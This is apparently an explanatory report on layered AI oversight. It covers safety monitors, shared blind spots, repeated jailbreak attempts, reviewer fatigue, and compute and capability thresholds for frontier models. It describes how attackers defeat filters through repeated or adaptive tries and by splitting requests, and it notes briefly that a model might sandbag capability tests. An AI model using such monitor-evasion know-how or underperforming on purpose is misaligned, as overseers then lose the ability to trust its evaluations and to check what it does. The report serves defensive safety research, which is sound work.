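Zhang and colleagues also combined the probe with a slower check, in which the model reads the input again with a safety policy. They chose thresholds to keep false alarms at about 5% for each arrangement. These are the shares of dangerous cases that each one caught on new photographs, using the small model SmolVLM2:

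| Arrangement | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 34.9% | 40.3% |
| Slower check alone | 10.1% | 26.0% |
| Serial: both must flag | 4.2% | 16.9% |
| Parallel: either may flag | 20.6% | 23.4% |

The serial system caught far less than the probe alone. The parallel system also did worse than the probe, presumably because both stages needed stricter thresholds to keep their combined false alarms within the limit.

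Changing the threshold can't always fix a monitor whose inputs have changed. If all the scores have shifted up or down, a new threshold restores the old performance. But if dangerous cases no longer score higher than harmless ones, no threshold will help. When Zhang and colleagues moved probes from one test set to the other, some flagged up to 79.5% of harmless cases. Resetting the thresholds brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of dangerous cases. Probes trained on the same test set they were tested on caught 30% to 41%, even when the photographs were new to them.

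### Shared blind spots

Missing a harmful request does little damage if the model would refuse it anyway. Misses matter mainly when the model would answer the request. Karne (2026) measured these misses separately in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three published test sets and wrote each in several wordings that asked for the same thing. The model Gemma-4-31B-IT responded eight times to each version, and a request counted as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. Karne then ran seven monitors on the requests, setting each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Four of the monitors were text guards, which are language models trained to label requests as safe or unsafe. The other three read the model's activations. For the wording that the model answered most often, with 340 requests answered and 307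 refused, the results were:

| Monitor | Type | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text guard | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text guard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text guard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |

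Every monitor caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The attention probe missed 55% of all the requests. If its misses had been unrelated to whether the model answered, it would have passed about 187 of the 340 answered requests, but it passed about 265.

Average recall doesn't show this gap because test sets consist mostly of requests that the model refuses. When the 647 requests were worded another way, the model answered only 71. Llama Guard 3 caught 77% of all 647 requests but only 35% of those 71. Its AUROC, another common measure, was 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so the refused requests dominate it too.

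Adding a second monitor helped little. Karne examined 344 requests that the model refused in their bluntest test version but answered in another. The best single monitor let 153 of them through. When a second monitor could also flag requests, the two together missed only 108, but false alarms rose from 1% to 1.8%. At that higher false-alarm rate, the best monitor alone missed 116.

With false alarms held at 1%, 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors missed more requests together than expected if their misses were independent. The excess was small. For the best pair, Karne counted 163 shared misses, compared with an expected 149. The confidence interval was entirely above the expected number for only four of the 15 pairs. The larger problem is that all seven monitors are weaker on the requests the model answers.

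*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that seven safeguards did not fail independently. For pairs without a text guard, 71% of the association between their failures disappeared after accounting for how easily each request got past the unprotected model. When the study measured safeguards together, more attacks got through than expected from the separate measurements in every comparison precise enough to tell.

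A first stage can use a lower threshold than the ones in Karne's main tests. With thresholds lowered to flag 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, the linear probe missed 107 of the 344 requests instead of 270, and WildGuard missed 39 instead of 177. Both still caught refused requests more often than answered ones.

Retraining reduced the blind spot more directly. Karne's tests suggest that the model and the monitors react to a request's wording as well as its intent, so Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests written in the same range of wordings. On answered requests that were not in the training data, recall rose from 24% to 89%, while false alarms on ordinary prompts stayed at about 1%. Average recall on 24 other test sets rose from 44% to 55%.

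The reworded harmless examples were needed to limit false alarms. Without them, recall reached 98%, but the guard flagged 16% of harmless requests with similar wording. Even with them, it flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4% before retraining. Karne used only single messages in English and did not retrain any activation probes, so it is uncertain whether the same method would repair the probes that Anthropic and Google use.

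### Repeated attempts

A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is an average over the requests people happen to send. It sets no limit on the miss rate for someone trying to get past the filter. That person can search for the rare inputs the filter misses and send only those.

Even someone who learns nothing from being blocked gains from trying again. Suppose the filter misses each try with probability p, independently of the others. It catches one try with probability 1 − p and all k tries with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

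chance of at least one miss in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Miss rate per try | 10 tries | 90 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a miss rate of 1%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% raises the number to about 690, which may deter a person but not necessarily a program.

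A test result means little without the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says that comparing one try with the best of 392 is like comparing two-year survival in one group of patients with three-year survival in another. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models declined to respond to risky prompts 98.7% of the time in a simulated test. According to Dataconomy's *openai adiciona filtro de ameacas aos seus modelos mais inteligentes* (2025), the company acknowledged that the test did not account for users who try new prompts after a block. If each try had an independent 1.3% chance of success, someone who made 50 tries would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once.

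Real tries are rarely independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that the formula may not hold when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty.

The formula gives too high a figure if some requests are harder to get past the filter than others. Suppose the filter misses 10% of tries at one request in ten and never misses the others. The average miss rate is 1%, so the formula predicts a 60% chance of success within 90 tries, but only the easy tenth of requests could ever succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets the chance of success vary between requests and treats repeated tries at one request separately from tries at random requests. The formula also overstates the risk when the tries are nearly identical, as with an agent's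 retries in auto mode.

If attackers learn from each block, their chance of success rises as they keep trying, and the formula gives too low a figure. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest to defeat AI defences, teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 89 tries against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The number of tries varied far more than it would if every try had the same chance of success.

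Developers can test repeated attempts directly instead of using the formula, which assumes that attempts are independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The result still depends on how good the attacker is.

### Training the layers separately

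Training the layers separately can reduce the blind spots they share. For biology, OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from the model's refusals of dangerous requests "to decorrelate our safeguards". A dangerous answer gets out only if the model gives it and the monitor misses it, so the two layers protect users better if they fail on different requests. Making the first stage and deep review differ would not have the same benefit, because deep review never receives the cases that the first stage clears.

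Separately trained layers can still make the same errors. The monitors in Karne's study came from several developers and included very different designs, but all were weakest on the requests that the model answered. Software engineers met the same problem when they had separate teams write versions of one program, hoping the versions would fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites work by Knight and Leveson that found they did not. A developer therefore has to measure how often the layers fail together.

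### Judging the whole account

A developer can detect repeated attempts if the system records them. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangerous requests and the developer suspends an account at the third flag. An attacker succeeds only if the monitor misses one of the first three tries, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With 90 tries and no suspension, the probability is about 60%.

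An attacker with 30 accounts is back to 90 tries and a 60% chance of success. False alarms also add up. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, a biologist who sends 1,000 will get about five flags and lose the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool for this reason. It sends suspicious accounts for deeper automated review and sometimes human review.

Account records can also reveal a dangerous project that someone has split into harmless-looking requests, much as banks add up cash deposits to detect customers who split them to avoid reporting requirements. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 with automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Such a system needs access to cleared requests as well as flagged ones, because the first stage may clear each part of the project.

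### Testing again

A good test result can become outdated when attackers find new methods. On OpenAI's standard test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time. OpenAI later tested it on severe biology attacks that AI attackers had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and it refused only 10.3% of them. Both figures are for the model without its monitors. The second is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to beat models of that generation. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same attacks, but that result doesn't cover the attacks that people will design for it.

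Retesting therefore has to include new attacks as well as old ones. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched automatically for new methods. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on its cybersecurity benchmark, but the automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them.

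## What happens when more cases are sent to deep review?

An operator whose first stage misses too many dangerous cases can lower the threshold and escalate more cases. By the product rule, this catches more dangerous cases as long as deep review stays as accurate as before. Human reviewers may become less accurate, because they have more cases to read and a smaller share of those cases is dangerous.

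### How escalating more can backfire

In the million-case example, the first stage escalated 50,000 cases, including 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, and deep review recognised 95% of those. Suppose people do the deep review and the operator doubles escalation to 100,000 cases. This brings in 5 of the 10 dangerous cases that the first stage used to miss, but the reviewers' sensitivity falls to 85%:

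| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous cases among them | 90 (1 in 556) | 95 (1 in 1,053) |
| Missed by the first stage | 10 | 5 |
| Missed by reviewers | 4.5 | 14.25 |
| Caught by the system | 85.5 | 80.75 |

The operator has doubled the reviewers' work but now catches about 5 fewer dangerous cases. A test of the first stage alone would show only that stage's improvement from 90% to 95%.

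The break-even point is 85.5 ÷ 95, or 90%. If the reviewers' sensitivity stays above that, the system catches more than before. In general, escalating more helps only if:

new reviewer sensitivity ÷ old reviewer sensitivity > old first-stage sensitivity ÷ new first-stage sensitivity

The result is worse if reviewers can't finish the queue. If they could still read only 50,000 of the 100,000 cases and picked them at random, they would catch about 45 of the 100 dangerous cases, even at 95% sensitivity. If they read the highest-scoring cases first, they would never reach the added cases and would catch 85.5, as before.

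The fall to 85% is an assumption. How far real reviewers' sensitivity drops depends on how they respond to rare targets and frequent alerts.

### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

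Experts show a similar pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers during this work, when about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Six of them later read all 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

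The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

Some kinds of target can also be rarer than others. Players of the game Airport Scanner search luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who recognises common attacks well may therefore still miss an unusual one.

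*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers became much less willing to say that one was present, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. In effect, reviewers raise their own threshold, so they give fewer false alarms and miss more targets.

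It is uncertain from these experiments how large the effect on reviewers would be in the million-case example. Most experiments compared a prevalence of 50% with 2% to 5%, whereas doubling escalation in the example lowers the dangerous share of the queue from 0.18% to 0.10%. Small studies also tended to report the largest effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. The effect was stronger when observers learned after every image whether they had been right, and reviewers in a working system seldom get that feedback.

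Some of the misses are also easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, a 2007 paper, attributes many misses to hasty responses that observers correct if they get the chance. This suggests letting reviewers reopen a case they have just cleared.

### What reduces the low-prevalence effect

Most other remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing observers which parts of an image they had not looked at. One method eliminated the effect by making observers pick the item that most resembled a target, whether or not a target was present. That amounts to a false alarm on every harmless image, so other researchers added a second step in which observers decided whether the chosen item was a target. But the effect returned when observers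 made that decision.

Planting known targets works better. Becker and colleagues had 32 students search for a T or an O among similar-looking letters. Adding displays with a known target, followed by feedback, raised detection on the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms. Wolfe's team had tried seven remedies earlier, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that those bursts also increased false alarms.

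Planted attacks may not prepare reviewers for a new kind of attack. In another of Becker's experiments, students who saw only one of the two letters in the planted displays got no better at finding the other. The method also needs a lot of planted cases. In the experiment with 32 students, planted displays raised the share with a target from 20% to 40%. To reach 40% in a queue of 100,000 cases with 95 dangerous ones, an operator would have to plant about 66,500.

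### Frequent alerts

Alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue, is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they become more frequent. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 clinicians at community health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million computer reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer tests.

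Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If one more reminder per visit really caused that drop, the clinician would receive 31% more reminders but act on about 8% fewer in total. This is the same kind of loss as in the million-case example.

Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was five percentage points higher. The number of patients or visits per clinician made no measurable difference. Removing uninformative alerts may therefore help more than reducing the overall workload.

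The study compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. It also measured how often clinicians accepted reminders but did not assess whether they were right to dismiss the rest.

Security analysts have even more reason to expect a false alarm. At one large security operation, about one in 10,000 daily alerts (0.01%) was linked to a real attack, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

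Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, point out that systems that escalate the riskiest cases usually assume reviewers' capacity is constant. For submarine crews, they propose raising the threshold for low-value alerts when signals such as depth and nearby traffic suggest the crew is busy. They have not yet tested whether those signals predict worse reviewing.

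### Reliance on the first verdict

Reviewers who can see the first stage's score may rely on it instead of judging the case themselves. This would reduce the benefit of a lower threshold, because the newly escalated cases have the lowest scores in the queue. A reviewer who trusts the scores would hurry through these cases and could miss the 5 extra dangerous ones in the example.

Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that people trust reliable automation too readily, especially when they are doing several tasks at once. There is little direct evidence from security reviewers. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an AI tool that guides analysts to the relevant features of a security alert. Without the tool, participants judged none of the detector's false alarms correctly.

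The false alarms probably looked malicious to both the detector and the participants. The study's other figures suggest that deference to the detector is a less likely explanation. They imply that the same participants correctly judged about 85% of the attacks the detector had missed, which people who simply followed it would have got wrong. The percentages also imply that there were only 13 participants, so the result may depend on a few unusual alerts.

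An operator can keep reviewers from relying on scores by hiding them and mixing in some cleared cases, as the court did with documents in the chicken case. The reviewers then lose any useful information in the scores.

### Anthropic's study of human approvers

Anthropic compared human approval with auto mode's automated check in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check blocked 89%:

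| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had served as deep review for the automated check, and the system had blocked a command only when both objected, it would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. If one objection had been enough, it would have stopped 943, just 6 more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so both seem to miss the same kinds of commands.

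Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The fall could come from fatigue or a growing expectation that every command would be harmless. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

People who saw only flagged commands would face far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully. In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Part of that gap may be because plans give users more to disagree with.

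Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the check would probably catch fewer than 89% of ambiguous ones.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because the two groups may have involved different users and tasks, and because an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

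### When escalating more works

Sending more cases to deep review is safer when a machine does the review and judges each case separately, because the size of the queue does not affect its verdicts. The flat detection rate in Anthropic's study is consistent with this, although the study varied session length rather than the escalation rate.

In the million-case example, a machine reviewer that stayed at 95% sensitivity would catch 90.25 dangerous cases instead of 85.5. If it shared a blind spot with the first stage, it would catch about 87.5. The total could not fall below 85.5, because the reviewer would give the same verdicts on the original 90 dangerous cases.

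Sending more cases to deep review takes more computing and produces more false alarms. If the machine wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, its false alarms would double from about 500 to about 1,000. People could then check the cases it flags, about 1,090 in total, of which one in 12 is dangerous. This would be far easier than reading all 100,000 escalated cases, of which one in 1,053 is dangerous, but people could still miss some of the dangerous cases the machine flagged.

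When people do the deep review, an operator can hire enough reviewers to keep each one's workload the same, much as a trauma centre needs extra staff to absorb over-triage. But each reviewer would still see dangerous cases about half as often.

An operator can measure the loss before making the change permanent by planting known dangerous cases in the reviewers' queue at both escalation rates. With about 140 planted cases at each rate, the operator would have roughly an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if sensitivity fell from 95% to 85%. The operator should spread the planted cases over a long period, as Evans and colleagues did, because planting them all at once would make dangerous cases more common in the queue and could make the reviewers look better than they are.

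## Can cheap filters decide which AI models need close evaluation?

The monitors described so far screen single messages or actions. Governments and AI developers also screen whole models, because a thorough evaluation takes too much expert time to repeat for every model. Filters written into law are based on the number of computing operations used to train a model, while developers run quick automated tests of what the model can do.

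A miss here is a model with dangerous capabilities that the filter clears, so nobody has to evaluate it closely. One such miss can do far more harm than a missed message, since everyone with access to the model could misuse it. The miss rate is also hard to estimate, because only a few leading models come out each year, far too few for the sampling methods that work on millions of messages.

### Why laws count training operations

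Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. A common approximation is:

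training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Heim and Koessler argue that this count is the best initial filter. It is cheap to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the model's design. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. The count is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold generally gets a weaker model, unless its training methods improve.

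Training compute is only indirectly connected with danger. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to be used mainly to select models for a closer look, and evaluations to be used to determine which safeguards a model finally needs. They compare this with US environmental rules, under which a full ecological risk assessment follows only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

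### The thresholds in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, both use compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler describe the European rules, and the California Department of Technology publishes the Californian definitions.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
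| Training that counts | The main training run and later work to improve the model before release | The main training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
| Legal effect | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | The model is a "frontier model" and its developer a "frontier developer" |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, with more duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |

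Crossing the European threshold triggers a close evaluation, while crossing the Californian one mainly obliges the developer to publish information. California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage major risks.

California cannot change its threshold quickly, because a change needs a new law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Lawmakers replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The first are due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour a simple count over a test of capabilities.

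A year after SB 53 passed, capable models that stayed below its computing threshold were a more pressing problem than models that crossed it. When the law passed, lawyers expected its scope to grow too wide. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that cheaper computing could push more models over the threshold.

### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶

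Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quotes Kaplan's article as also saying that many of the models used "considerably less". The post also cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. If so, Anthropic's count covers roughly the same training as California's, and the models are below the legal threshold.

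Models can advance the frontier without crossing the threshold because training methods keep improving. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this improvement by training small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019 for the same result, an efficiency improvement of about 1.9 times a year.

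The US government had used the 10²⁶ threshold in an executive order in October 2023. If the number of operations needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 1.9 each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ then would need about 1.5 × 10²⁵ three years later. This is a rough illustration, because Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than California's threshold, and their tests were fairly easy.

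Heim and Koessler foresaw that better methods would weaken the link between compute and capability, and recommended updating thresholds as this happened. Anthropic's statement is therefore evidence against leaving the threshold at 10²⁶ for years, but not against using compute as a filter.

### What the laws still cover

European law would probably still cover most of these Claude models, because its presumption applies above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, is below the Californian threshold but at five times the European one. The AI Act as adopted also lets the European Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, but someone first has to notice how capable the model is.

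California's law can also apply through the developer's status, though this covers the company better than the individual model. A developer counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, one model above 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's statement is about most Claude models, not all, and one commenter on the forum post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did cross the threshold. If that is right, Anthropic remains a frontier developer regardless of how much compute its other models used.

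Several duties still apply to individual models. According to the National Law Review, a developer must issue a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The bill text from the California Legislature likewise refers to assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of "its frontier models". A covered company could therefore release a very capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations without issuing a transparency report for it.

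The gap is wider for a company that has never started a training run above 10²⁶ operations, because SB 53 does not apply to it, however capable its models are.

### Lowering the threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. A draft federal bill circulating in Congress in October 2026 treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attributed the draft to Anthropic and warned that the bill would eventually affect most of Silicon Valley.

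Sacks is right that smaller companies could reach 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that this would cost about $7 million, compared with $70 million for 10²⁶. They cite evidence that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that trend held, the cost of 10²⁵ operations would have fallen to about $3 million by late 2026, not counting staff and earlier experiments.

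Sacks's other argument is weaker. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. But according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than ten times the threshold. Raising it towards 10²⁷ would clear more of them.

The burden on small companies also depends on what developers must do when their models exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude measures with cheap duties. A small company could easily afford to notify a regulator and share the results of a few standard tests, but not to undergo a months-long expert evaluation. A revenue test like California's would protect small companies further, but it would also clear any dangerous model that one of them trains.

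### Capability and developer triggers

A capability trigger would apply the law to any model that can do certain dangerous things, however little compute it used. This comes closer to the law's purpose, but someone has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the filter is supposed to decide which models to test. The tests also can't be run before training. Heim and Koessler therefore reject capability evaluations as an initial filter but recommend them as the next step.

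Pretraining loss is a possible compromise. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies use limits based on loss and other measures to pace their own progress. A legal threshold based on loss would catch a model that reached the same predictive ability with less compute. But it would not measure capabilities gained from reinforcement learning, so it could still miss models that became dangerous at that stage.

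A developer trigger applies to companies instead of individual models. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed ballot measure that would create a state commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research in California above a certain scale.

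Rules of this kind would help close the gap that Anthropic's statement exposed, because regulators already know who the leading developers are. If the duties applied to all of a covered company's models, the company could no longer avoid them by training a model efficiently. But it would also have to report on many harmless models unless a second filter removed them, and the rules could still miss a small new developer.

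California may go further. In November 2026, the Governor announced recommendations for baseline standards that would bind all AI companies, including independent safety testing during training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the 10²⁶ threshold remains in force.

### Quick capability tests

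Developers apply a second filter to models that already exist. Many have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they consider too dangerous without strong safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Testing for such a capability directly is slow. In one method the Forum describes, novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. A study like this needs volunteers, laboratory space and safety precautions. However, an automated test, in which software sets questions or tasks and marks the answers, can run on every new version of a model.

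Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set out such a two-tier process. A preliminary assessment determined whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. There were two ways to qualify:

- The model did much better on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. The policy defined this as a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more operations.
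- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Under the policy, a model that met neither condition needed no further testing. The six-month rule worked like a repeat screening. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the example shows how a quick test can account for better training methods, which a fixed count of operations cannot.

### How a quick test can miss

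Quick tests often miss a capability because the testers did not do enough to bring it out, a problem known as weak elicitation. Suppose a developer orders a full assessment when a model solves at least 100 of 200 laboratory-planning tasks. With a plain prompt, the model solves 80, and the developer clears it. But users who give the same model a search tool and several attempts at each task could get it to solve 120, which would have been enough to require the full assessment.

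The gap can be large. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar improvements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They recommend applying such improvements before measuring a model's capabilities, though this makes the test slower and more expensive. A developer can also lower the threshold for a full assessment to leave a margin. If better tools typically add 40 solved tasks, a threshold of 60 instead of 100 would have caught this model, which solved 80.

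A model could also deliberately do worse than it can, and a low score would then be poor evidence that it is safe.

Tests can also become too easy. If every new model solves nearly all the tasks, the developer has to find harder tasks or send every model for a full assessment, which avoids misses but means the test no longer saves any work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the capabilities models need for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

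One filter can catch models that the other misses only if either filter is enough to trigger a full assessment. Suppose ten of the models released in a year need a full assessment. Six are above the compute threshold, and quick tests flag five of those six and three of the four below it. If a law requires quick tests only for models above the threshold, and full assessments only for models the tests flag, five of the ten get a full assessment. If being above the threshold or being flagged is enough, nine do. The second rule requires developers to run quick tests on models below the threshold too, and to do more full assessments of harmless models.

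## How should the first-stage threshold be set for AI oversight?

A developer with a two-tier monitor can set the first-stage threshold in three main ways. It can weigh the resources a review takes against the harm the review might prevent, cap the share of dangerous cases the first stage may miss, or escalate as many cases as deep review can handle. In all three, the developer escalates the highest-scoring cases first, and only the cutoff differs.

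### Weighing the cost of review against the harm

Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous and L the loss if its harm goes ahead. Clearing the case has an expected cost of pL. Escalating it costs c for the review, which stops the harm with probability s, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − s)L. Escalating is therefore cheaper when:

c + p(1 − s)L < pL

p > c ÷ (sL)

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived thresholds of this kind for doctors deciding whether to test a patient. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. Google DeepMind's two-threshold monitor sorts requests in the same way.

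Suppose a human reviewer costs $5 a case and review stops 95% of harms. For AI review, *StepShield* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, gives a price of $0.0003 for a small language model to check one step of an agent's work. The rule then gives these thresholds:

| Loss from one dangerous case | Escalate to a person if the chance of danger exceeds | Escalate to an AI reviewer if it exceeds |
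|---|---|---|
| $100, such as a small scam | 1 in 19 | 1 in 317,000 |
| $1 billion, a catastrophe | 1 in 190 million | 1 in 3 trillion |

For the catastrophe, the rule means reviewing almost every case. In the million-case example, about 1 in 95,000 of the cleared cases was dangerous. If those dangers were catastrophic, the average cleared case would be 2,000 times as risky as the rule allows, even with human review at $5 per case. A developer also couldn't realistically show that any group of cases was safe enough to clear, because the rule of three would require 570 million reviews with no dangerous case found.

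The result depends heavily on L, which is very hard to estimate because a dangerous answer from a chatbot may never lead to an attack. If one in 10,000 such answers would cause a $1 billion disaster, L is $100,000, and the threshold for human review rises to 1 in 19,000. People could then skip most of the cleared cases in the example.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn against counting the same risk twice. If a developer calls a request dangerous only when it would lead to an attack, p already includes the chance of an attack, so L must not include it again. They also note that doctors seldom use the original model, because its thresholds often seem implausible compared with the ones doctors follow in practice.

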